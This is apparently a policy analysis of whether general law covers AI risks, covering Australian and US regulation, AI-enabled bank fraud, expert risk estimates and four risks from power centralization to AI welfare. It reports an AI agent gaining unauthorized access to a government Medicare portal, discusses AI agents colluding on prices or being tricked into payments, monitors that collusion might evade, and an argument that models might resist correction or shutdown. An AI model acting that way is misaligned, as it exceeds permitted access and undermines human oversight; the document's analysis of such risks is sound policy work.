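General law is already in force when a new AI model comes out, while new legislation may lag behind. Hung and colleagues found that several of the enacted documents in their collection took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

General laws can also stay useful for longer than rules written for a specific technology. The Productivity Commission (2024), which advises the Australian government on economic policy, argued that regulation already covers most AI risks and that any new rules should be technology-agnostic, applying whatever tool someone uses. For example, a general ban on fraud would still apply if fraudsters moved from cloned voices to a new technique, which a ban on voice-cloning fraud would not cover.

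Sector regulators know their industries and can already inspect and fine companies. An advantage of liability is that it doesn't require anyone to predict the harm. A company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no legislator has listed.

Some technical safeguards are general too. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so protecting its weights or filtering its inputs and outputs can reduce many risks at once. A gap analysis that looks for a separate rule on each risk misses this protection. But filters work best when a dangerous request looks dangerous, as when someone asks how to make a nerve agent. A scammer's request for a message from a daughter asking her mother for money is harder to filter, because people send such messages honestly every day.

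### Australia's decision to rely on existing law

In December 2025 the Australian government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and stepped back from earlier plans for tougher rules on high-risk uses, according to Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* gives the reasons for this approach: Australian law is largely technology-neutral, regulators understand their own fields, and the government could still add targeted rules against particular harms. A Treasury review had found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for other goods. Regulators would report any gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute, which would test models and give advice but leave enforcement to the regulators.

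Earlier official work gave the plan only partial support. According to ADM+S, an Australian research center on automated decision-making, two and a half years of consultation had found existing laws inadequate for AI. It says the government then dropped the resulting proposal for mandatory guardrails with almost no explanation. The TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), a review by the medicines and medical devices regulator, found that a complex network of national and state laws already governs health care. But it suggested that the proposed guardrails could help where there were gaps, and the government abandoned them five months later. Using such a review as evidence of protection therefore requires checking that the measures it counted on still exist.

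The new institute also took time to set up. In March, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) noted in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that the institute was still recruiting. By July it had begun testing frontier models and had finished a project on multi-agent risks, according to a ministerial statement published by the Attorney-General's Department.

The government changed course that month. The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes a move to mandatory national standards and an Office of AI, with legislation expected in early 2027. In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator. According to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026), companies would have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models, and the regulator could penalize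 them.

The November plans respond to an incident that White describes in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The incident may not explain the July reversal, since the government didn't commission its review of the incident until September. The new duties are still only planned, so Australia continues to rely on existing law.

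Australia also still relies on its existing regulators. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, separates two "horizons" of AI safety. The first includes children's apps, medical devices, workplace surveillance and automated welfare decisions, which existing protections already address in some form. The second covers high-impact risks from frontier AI. This division is sensible because a medical regulator knows what a safe device looks like, but no traditional regulator oversees AI developers as a sector.

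### US agencies' claims to cover AI

In April 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division took a similar position, jointly declaring that their existing powers apply to automated systems. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices.

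Some of this protection has since weakened. In January 2025 the employment commission removed its AI guidance from its website. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. These rules forbid practices that harm one group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. They are important for AI because a victim of a biased hiring model can rarely prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

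The employment statute did not change, and rejected applicants can still sue, but they get less help from the government than they did in 2023. An analyst who only checked whether the statute was in force would have missed this.

### Where general rules fall short

Many general rules depend on what a person knew or intended. Australia's offense of unauthorized access to restricted data, for example, applies only if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorized. OpenAI has said that its agent's access to the Medicare portal was unintentional, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). If so, perhaps no human committed a crime, even though a human who did the same thing on purpose would have.

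The government's review asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offense, which could avoid the problem by making guilt depend on what precautions the company took. Australia already has such an offense for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it.

Similarly, US law against price fixing does not clearly cover collusion between AI agents. The law applies to the companies that use pricing programs, but it requires an agreement between competitors, and two programs that separately learn to keep prices high may never make one.

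Responsibility can also be hard to assign when one company trains a model, another adapts it, a third offers it to the public and a user gives it instructions. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought developers shouldn't be held mainly responsible for security weaknesses, because those who deploy a system are better placed to protect it. The same expert noted that even ordinary software vendors are hard to hold responsible for flaws in their products. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, which more data won't resolve. Until courts or legislators decide who is responsible, each company can hope that another will pay, so liability gives them all a weaker incentive to be careful.

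Regulators also need to know what has happened. Bot Mutiny reports that the Australian government commissioned its review after OpenAI told it about the agent. A less forthcoming company might have kept quiet, so the review recommended that the government consider making it mandatory to report misaligned behavior, as well as cyber incidents, within a set time.

Finally, a harm can be large overall but too small in any one sector for that sector's regulator to act. Hung and colleagues observe that gaps tend to occur when harms are indirect or cumulative, or when nobody is clearly responsible. The devaluation of human effort is an example. Copyright protects particular works, and Australia has ruled out an exception that would let companies mine them freely for data. But copyright doesn't protect illustrators as a profession from cheaper competition, and no regulator is responsible for doing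 so.

### Four questions about a general rule

An analyst can test a claim that general law handles a risk by taking each relevant rule and asking:

- Does it reach someone who causes the harm or could prevent it?
- Does it cover the conduct?
- Does anyone have the power to enforce it?
- Has anyone used it in a comparable case?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the rule probably gives little protection. The fourth question is a check on whether the first three answers are true in practice. An unused rule may still deter people, but then there should be some sign that companies have changed their behavior because of it.

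AI-enabled bank fraud in the United States is a good test case because fraud law is old and banks are closely supervised. The count of 160 federal documents on fraud needs checking, because an appendix to the study by Hung and colleagues pairs the fraud label with the description of weapons and cyberattacks, and the weapons and cyberattacks label with the description of fraud. If the labels are wrong, the fraud count is 112. Either way, the count omits the general laws that provide most of the protection against fraud, because the archive's rules exclude them.

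Two hypothetical crimes differ in who sends the money. In the first, a criminal clones a customer's voice, persuades her bank's helpline to reset her password, and sends $8,000 from her account through a payment app. In the second, the criminal clones her daughter's voice and begs for help, and the customer sends the $8,000 herself.

| Rule | Whom it reaches | What it covers | Who can enforce it | Use |
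|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire and bank fraud statutes | The criminal | Both crimes, whatever the tool | Federal prosecutors | Routine, but many scammers work from abroad |
| Electronic Fund Transfer Act (1978) | The customer's bank | Refunds for the first crime but generally not the second | Federal regulators, and customers in court | Routine for unauthorized payments |
| Bank Secrecy Act (1970) | The banks that send and receive the money | Failures to check customers' identity or report suspicious payments | The Treasury and bank supervisors | Large fines, such as those against TD Bank in 2024 |
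| FTC impersonation rule (2024) | The criminal | Posing as a business or government agency, so neither crime | The FTC | Several cases |
| Tort law | Possibly the maker of the voice-cloning tool | Unsettled | Victims in court | Unsettled |

The 1978 law deals fairly well with the first crime, even though it predates voice cloning. The customer didn't authorize the payment, so if she reports it promptly she should get most or all of her money back. The bank then bears the loss unless it can recover the money, which gives it a strong reason to improve its checks.

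In the second crime, the customer made the payment herself. The act protects people only against transfers that someone else makes without permission, so her bank generally owes her nothing. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the operator of the Zelle payment network and three large banks, accusing them of failing to protect customers from fraud, but it dropped the case three months later. New York's attorney general sued the operator in August 2025, so a state may yet obtain some of what the federal agency sought.

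The Bank Secrecy Act helps with both crimes by making it harder to open an account under a false name and collect the money. In November 2024 the Treasury's financial crimes unit warned banks about forged identity documents made with AI and asked them to label such cases in their reports. These measures are useful against organized scammers, but they don't entitle the victim to a refund.

The maker of the voice-cloning tool faces the least legal risk. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, arguing that the company had supplied the means of deception because its AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC obtained an order against Rytr but set it aside in December 2025. That makes a similar federal case against a voice-cloning company less likely, although victims could still try to sue.

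General law therefore leaves at least four things uncovered or poorly covered: payments that victims make themselves, criminals whom US prosecutors can't reach, companies that supply the tools, and, most recently, payments by AI agents. An expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues warned that financial institutions often can't distinguish an agent on someone's device from the owner. If a customer gives an agent access to her account and a fraudulent website tricks it into paying, the bank may say that she authorized the payment. The 1978 act has an exception for people a customer has given access, but it was not written with software in mind.

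The gap for payments that victims make themselves existed before voice cloning, though AI probably increases the losses by making false pleas more convincing. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000, whether or not the scammer used AI. A US legislator who responded to the low count for finance with a bill about AI in banking could easily miss the most useful change, which is to payments law.

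Fraud is far from solved, so it shouldn't be counted as handled just because it is illegal. People told the US Federal Trade Commission they lost more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, about a quarter more than the year before. Nobody knows how much of this involved AI.

### Whether the experts already took the law into account

Testing every law against every risk would take a long time, but the business-as-usual ratings from Saeri and colleagues offer a shortcut. The business-as-usual scenario assumes that existing practices continue, including enforcement of the law, so the experts should have taken that enforcement into account in their ratings.

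If the estimate takes existing safeguards into account, the 18.0% chance of a catastrophe from power centralization is what remains after competition law, constitutional limits and all other safeguards have had their effect. Someone who accepts that figure and then says that general law handles the risk is counting the same protection twice. A high estimate is therefore evidence against the claim that the risk is already handled.

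But the experts could only take into account laws they knew about. The published breakdown of participants covers their region, employer, gender and risk expertise, but not their legal training. Some clearly considered the law, including one who raised the vulnerability ratings for some developers because of possible lawsuits and European fines. Others may not have considered it at all.

An expert's ignorance of the law matters less when estimating harms that already happen, because actual losses reflect whatever the law prevents. One expert based a fraud estimate on AI-enabled scams that, by the expert's account, already cost more than $20 billion a year worldwide. At that rate, losses would reach the survey's $100 billion threshold in five years. Power centralization has no such record, so experts had to imagine how courts and regulators would respond. Inferring from expert estimates whether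 existing law is enough is therefore least reliable for unprecedented risks, where it would be most useful.

A rough calculation shows how much experts' ignorance of general law could inflate their estimates of a risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 24% without general law and is 12% with it. If half the experts allowed for the law and half ignored it, their average estimate would be 18%, one and a half times the true figure. If all of them ignored it and their average was 18%, general law would have to remove about 94% of the risk to bring the true chance down to 1%. Leaving aside other errors in the ratings, a risk that experts put at 18% is therefore minor only if general law is very effective.

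The scenario has other limits. It doesn't specify whether a court that first applies an old law to AI in 2028 is continuing an existing practice. The estimates also cover harm worldwide, while most laws apply in one country, so the United States could control a risk at home that remains high elsewhere. The experts also answered in late 2025, before Australia changed its plans. The most serious doubt is whether they overlooked relevant law. Researchers could test this by giving half of a new panel a short summary of that law. If those experts gave much lower estimates than the rest, the original panel had probably overlooked it.

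In the meantime, the four questions can be applied to competition law, the most obvious general protection against concentrated power. It covers AI companies, and US agencies can enforce it and have done so against large technology firms. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. But US law doesn't forbid a company from dominating a market by building a better product, which is one way an AI developer could become extremely powerful. Competition law also doesn't stop a government from using AI to entrench itself. Anyone who believes that general law already handles power centralization would have to name other rules that cover both cases.

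## How a gap analysis can reach a verdict

Severity, tractability and existing law each answer part of the question. To judge a particular risk, an analyst has to put the evidence together, and the order matters because some checks are cheap and can end the inquiry early. The analyst first decides whose effort is at stake, where, and over what period, and then works through seven steps:

1. Check that the documents could have contained the missing rules. If the collection leaves out the kind of law that would deal with the risk, the gap may exist only in the collection.
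2. Estimate the residual risk.
3. Look for a stated reason for the omission, and check whether it comes with criteria, evidence, a substitute and a condition for reopening the decision.
4. Test the general mechanisms by asking whether each one reaches the right people, covers the conduct, has an enforcer and has a record of use.
5. Judge tractability for a named actor with a named budget.
6. Compare similar institutions that face similar harm, and find out why some act and others don't.
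7. Report that the risk is neglected, reasonably deprioritized or undetermined, with a level of confidence and the finding that would change the verdict.

Residual risk comes before the stated reason because an analyst who reads an institution's explanation first may judge the harm by the institution's standards.

Confidence can be high if at least two independent kinds of evidence support the verdict and nothing important contradicts it. It is moderate if one step is weak, and low if a single new finding could easily reverse the verdict. The right verdict is "undetermined" when nobody has the evidence needed for a decisive step. The confidence level then describes how sure the analyst is that the evidence is missing.

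### Separate scores in health research

Funders of health research have a similar problem. They have to choose among hundreds of proposed studies whose benefits nobody can measure in advance. Many use the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) describes it as the most widely used approach to the task.

As Rudan explained in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (2016), the organizers first specify the population, the health problem, the region, the time scale and how much risk the funder will accept. Experts then propose studies and score each one on several criteria. The standard five are whether the study could answer its question, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or program, whether anyone could deliver and afford that treatment or program, how much disease it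 could prevent, and whether it would make health more equal.

*Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia*, an early application, counted a yes as 1, a no as 0 and an informed but undecided answer as 0.5. Experts who didn't know enough to answer left the question blank. If 24 experts say yes, 8 are undecided and 8 say no, the proposal scores (24 + 4) ÷ 40, or 70%.

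The result is a table with one score for each criterion. The organizers can also average the scores, giving extra weight to the criteria that funders or the public care about most. The separate scores remain in the table for anyone who disagrees with the weights.

A gap analysis should keep its scores separate too. The following scores are invented.

| | Residual risk is large | General law leaves a gap | The planned effort would help | Product | Average |
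|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk C | 90% | 80% | 25% | 18% | 65% |
| Risk D | 50% | 60% | 60% | 18% | 57% |

The products are identical, but the two risks call for different work. Risk C is probably serious, but the planned effort probably wouldn't reduce it, so it needs research into remedies or a much larger budget. Risk D is less alarming, but the planned effort would probably help. Averaging the scores puts Risk C first and hides how unlikely the planned effort is to reduce it.

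Multiplication also compounds errors. If each of the three scores is 20% too high, the product is 73% too high. A missing score is worse, because the analyst has to invent a number before multiplying.

The factors in the ITN formula can be multiplied because they are quantities whose units combine into good done per dollar. But a CHNRI score is roughly the share of experts who said yes. A score of 80% on disease prevention doesn't mean twice as many lives saved as a score of 40%, so multiplying such scores doesn't yield an estimate of anything.

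Rudan reports that rankings become very stable with 45 to 55 scorers. By that standard, Saeri and colleagues had enough experts rating the severity of power centralization (80) but too few rating environmental harm (34). O'Brien and colleagues also fell short, with only a few experts rating each of the top research areas.

*Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015* acknowledges other limits of the method: its list might have missed good ideas, and the scores reflected the opinions of a limited group. A gap analysis likewise can't reach a verdict on a risk that its catalogue leaves out.

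In another paper of the same series, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) reviewed the first 50 exercises. When researchers didn't know how much harm a health problem did, what caused it or what might work against it, studies to find out usually came first. An analyst who reports that a risk is undetermined can likewise propose the measurement that would settle the question.

### How much one finding can change

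An analyst can use Bayes' rule to decide which evidence is worth collecting. For each possible explanation, the analyst multiplies its starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

In the invented example below, exactly one of three explanations accounts for low coverage of some risk. A real analysis would also include low tractability and allow for several causes at once.

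| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of low coverage | Probability after low coverage | Chance that general law fails a test | Probability after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 40% | 80% | 42% | 80% | 66% |
| The risk is minor | 30% | 75% | 30% | 50% | 29% |
| General law handles it | 30% | 70% | 28% | 10% | 5% |

Low coverage is about equally likely under all three explanations, so finding it raises the probability of neglect by only two percentage points. Counting thousands more documents would tell an analyst little more about which explanation is right.

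Now suppose the analyst tests the general law and finds that it doesn't cover the conduct. This would be surprising if general law were handling the risk, so the probability of that explanation falls from 28% to 5%. Neglect, which started out slightly more likely than that explanation, is now 12 times as likely. If the analyst had found that the law does cover the conduct, the probability of neglect would have fallen to about 18%.

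The failed test is much weaker evidence about whether the risk is minor, since nobody may have bothered to update the law for a small danger. The best next step is therefore to investigate severity. Suppose the investigation has a 70% chance of producing a high estimate of residual risk if the risk is neglected, and a 20% chance under either of the other explanations. A high estimate would then raise the probability of neglect from 66% to 87%.

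This calculation treats the two findings as independent evidence. If the experts rated the risk high because they already knew the law had failed, 87% is too high.

### Four risks compared

The table applies the procedure to four risks that appear in few of the 684 federal documents. Each column has its own actor and budget, because a verdict for Congress may not hold for a research funder.

| | Power centralization | Multi-agent risks | Environmental harm | AI welfare |
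|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor and budget** | Congress, a year of one committee's staff time | A research agency, $10 million over two years | Congress, a year of one committee's staff time | A research funder, $2 million over two years |
| **Could the documents have shown it?** | Partly | Partly | Mostly not | Yes, for federal law |
| **Residual risk** | High | Uncertain | Disputed | Not measured |
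| **Stated reason** | None found | None found | Faster construction | None found at federal level |
| **General protection** | Partial | Partial | Broad but weakening | None clearly applies |
| **Tractability** | Plausible but untested | Good | Better through general law | Good for research |
| **Similar institutions** | The EU regulates large platforms in advance | Australia's institute has studied the risk | The EU makes data centers report energy use | AI companies disagree |
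| **Verdict** | Neglected | Neglected | AI-specific limits reasonably deprioritized | Undetermined |
| **Confidence** | Moderate | Low | Low | High |

### Power centralization

The catalogue entry combines two dangers. A few companies could dominate the economy, or a small group could use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. The experts who rated the entry seem to have had both in mind. One told Saeri and colleagues that established companies could use their control of computing and distribution to force start-ups into distressed sales. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) focuses more on unchecked power. Automation could reduce the value of human labor and give a small group a huge AI workforce, so the group would no longer need the cooperation of many other people.

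The 21 federal documents understate Congress's interest in market dominance, because the collection leaves out competition bills that don't address AI. In January 2022 a Senate committee approved the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products, but the full Senate never voted on it. Legislators had therefore considered the problem, even though they failed to act on it.

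Competition law gives some protection. In September 2025 the judge in the Google search case applied existing law to a new AI product by barring the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. Staff at the FTC (2025) have studied the partnerships between the largest cloud providers and AI developers. AI companies also take the law seriously enough that they asked Congress and regulators for broad protection from antitrust liability so that they could slow down development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

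That request shows how action on one risk can make another worse. A joint slowdown might ease the race between developers, but the exemption could help the leading companies keep out competitors. A committee that looked only at competitive dynamics might miss the effect on concentrated power.

The evidence against relying on competition law is stronger. A staff study doesn't bind anyone. In September, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it concerns harm to consumers rather than market power. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues wrote that "antitrust moves slowly" and expected practical measures to target safety instead of competition.

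Constitutions and elections protect better than competition law against a government that uses AI to entrench itself, but they partly depend on the government needing people's work and consent. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that strikes, boycotts and votes may lose force as AI replaces human labor. If so, the past success of these checks is weak evidence that they will keep working.

Outside government, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* put AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. Hadshar, who wrote the organization's article on the subject, described the article in *New 80k problem profile* as one of the only overviews of the whole risk. The two sources shouldn't count as independent opinions, but the shortage of overviews is easy to check and suggests that little work had been done on the subject.

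The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on the largest platforms without requiring a court to find first that they abused their power. The comparison with the United States is imperfect, because the EU hosts few of the leading AI developers and has less to lose by regulating them.

A congressional committee could start with the AI systems that federal agencies buy. It could require these systems to refuse clearly illegal orders and have outside auditors check them for hidden instructions that favor particular people. Nobody has measured how much this would reduce the risk, so confidence in the verdict can't be high. The case that a risk is neglected is stronger for a seizure of power than for market dominance, which an active body of law already partly addresses.

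Two findings could change the verdict. A new expert panel might rate the two dangers separately and give a seizure of power a very low probability. Or courts, military lawyers and agency officials might work through a realistic scenario and show that someone would have the legal authority and the practical means to stop a seizure.

### Multi-agent risks

The nine federal documents leave out some relevant activity. NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, a month after the collection's cutoff. The collection also has no state laws, though in October 2025 New York banned software that coordinates rents among landlords and California restricted shared pricing programs. Those laws deal with competitors that use a common program, so they may not cover separate agents that learn to collude.

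The experts' estimates leave the severity of multi-agent risks uncertain, and in their written comments they described the danger differently. One thought that interactions between agents mainly make other risks worse and that transparency and proper controls on AI systems would reduce them. Another expected people to depend on millions of agents so heavily that they could no longer "just turn it off" when something went wrong.

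If ordinary controls on single agents also work when many agents interact, general safeguards already provide much of the protection. Researchers can test this in simulated markets and computer networks by giving each agent a monitor that works well when the agent acts alone, then counting how often collusion or a chain of failures gets past the monitors.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders pay for such test environments within two years and list them among projects that would cost less than $10 million. Multi-agent research also ranked well in their survey, so the work looks tractable for a research agency with this budget.

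Strong interest among researchers is also a reason to doubt that the area is neglected, since other funders may already be paying for the best projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems, started with a commitment of $15 million. Australia's AI Safety Institute has completed a project on multi-agent risks. The area is neglected only if total spending is small, and nobody seems to have added it up.

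For the research agency, the verdict is therefore that multi-agent risks are neglected, with low confidence. Collusion is a better candidate for that verdict than failures inside one company. The verdict for Congress is undetermined, because drafters don't yet know what a useful rule would require. Hung and colleagues warn that waiting too long could force hurried legislation, which is another reason to do the research now.

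The agency should change its mind if a count of grants showed that tens of millions of dollars a year already go to the same experiments, or if the experiments showed that single-agent monitors catch nearly all the dangerous interactions.

### Environmental harm

Most of the relevant law is missing from the collection. The Clean Air Act limits pollution from power plants and data center generators, the Clean Water Act covers what data centers discharge into rivers, and the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects they approve. None of these laws was written for AI. The number of documents found on environmental harm, 38, is therefore a poor measure of how much protection exists.

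General law can cover a problem without preventing it, as happened in Memphis, Tennessee. The AI company xAI ran gas turbines at a data center there for about a year before the county health department gave it an air permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The law covered the company and the pollution, and someone had the power to enforce it, but nearby residents had already breathed the exhaust for months when the department issued the permit.

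Federal protection has also weakened. In June 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal its limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. A month later the president ordered agencies to speed up environmental review for large data centers, on the grounds that the country needed to build AI infrastructure quickly. That is a stated reason, but it concerns the benefits of construction and doesn't show that the harm is small.

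Experts disagree about the scale of the harm. Some of those behind the 17% estimate may not have separated AI's contribution from environmental damage in general. One described a risk that was "already severe without AI" and that nobody was likely to tackle. Another expected only minor or moderate harm from companies with efficient equipment and good management.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centers of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3% in 2030. Their electricity use caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. The EPA estimated in 2023 that each tonne does $190 of damage. At that rate, five years of such emissions would do about $171 billion of damage, more than the survey's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

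But AI accounts for only part of what data centers do. If its share were a quarter, the damage would be about $43 billion. Its share would have to be nearly 60% to reach the threshold. Most of the damage from carbon dioxide also comes decades after its release, outside the survey's five-year period. Growing emissions, however, push the figure up. People can therefore agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether the harm is catastrophic.

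Even if it is, a law about AI may be the wrong remedy. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from powering a chatbot or a steel mill, and a limit on power plants covers both. If Congress limited only the emissions of AI data centers, their owners could buy existing clean power and leave other customers with coal and gas. A committee would probably do more good by strengthening general environmental law.

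Reporting is an exception. The EU requires data centers above a certain size to report their energy and water use, and developers of general-purpose AI to document how much energy their models consume. Similar requirements in the United States would help settle the dispute over scale, and in this case measurement should come first.

It is therefore reasonable, with low confidence, to give low priority to limits written only for AI. The environmental harm itself may still not be under control. The verdict would change if there were evidence that data centers regularly avoid permits that other industries have to obtain, or metered data showing local harms that general law can't address.

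### AI welfare

The survey by Saeri and colleagues couldn't measure harm to AI systems because its severity scale had nowhere to record it.

The questions about vulnerability had the same flaw. They covered only human roles and institutions, so an expert couldn't rate an AI system as vulnerable. The experts disagreed about whether they were rating responsibility for harm to AI systems or for harm to people.

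Their comments show that the answers had little in common. One expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk amounts to nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. A chance that small can hardly be expressed by distributing 100 percentage points, and the top level of the scale covers everything from a million deaths up. This expert's ratings would therefore look almost the same as those of someone who saw no danger.

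Another expert thought today's systems were very probably irrelevant to welfare, and expected that people who wrongly believed otherwise would make bad decisions that harmed humans. A third named the neglect of AI welfare as one of the three risks that worried them most. Averaging such answers doesn't produce an estimate of any one thing.

A better survey would ask separately how likely it is that a given kind of system can suffer, how many such systems there will be, how bad their suffering could be, and what would reduce it. It would then ask about the harm people might do to one another by treating AI systems as if they could suffer.

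Companies have started to act without these answers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, which took effect on November 12. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban applies only in extreme cases and allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Such a narrow rule places little burden on users, so it could be worthwhile even if the chance that models can suffer is small. But nobody knows whether abusive conversations are bad for a model, or whether stopping them helps.

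Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. If he is right, a count of zero federal documents is what we should want. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters would become very hard to control.

This second argument could be right even if AI systems can suffer, and researchers should test it. They could train two copies of a model that differ only in what they learn about their own welfare, then compare how often each resists correction or shutdown. The argument applies most directly to what developers teach their models. It is weaker against a rule about how users behave, although models may learn about such a rule from public text.

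Idaho and Utah have passed laws that refuse legal personhood to AI. Animals aren't legal persons either, but cruelty laws protect them, so refusing personhood doesn't settle whether AI systems need protection. A federal law would be premature because nobody knows what it should require.

Research is easier to justify. 80,000 Hours lists the moral status of digital minds as an emerging priority, one level below its core problems. For $2 million, a funder could pay for a better survey and for the training experiment. Both would be useful whichever side turned out to be right.

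The verdict on AI welfare as a whole is undetermined. Confidence in that verdict is high because no one has estimated the residual risk or tested the proposed protections. The verdict would move toward neglect if researchers found a reliable sign of suffering in current systems and a way to reduce it without weakening human control. The lack of attention would be reasonable if strong evidence showed that such systems can't have experiences, or if experiments showed that every promising form of protection makes models much harder to control.
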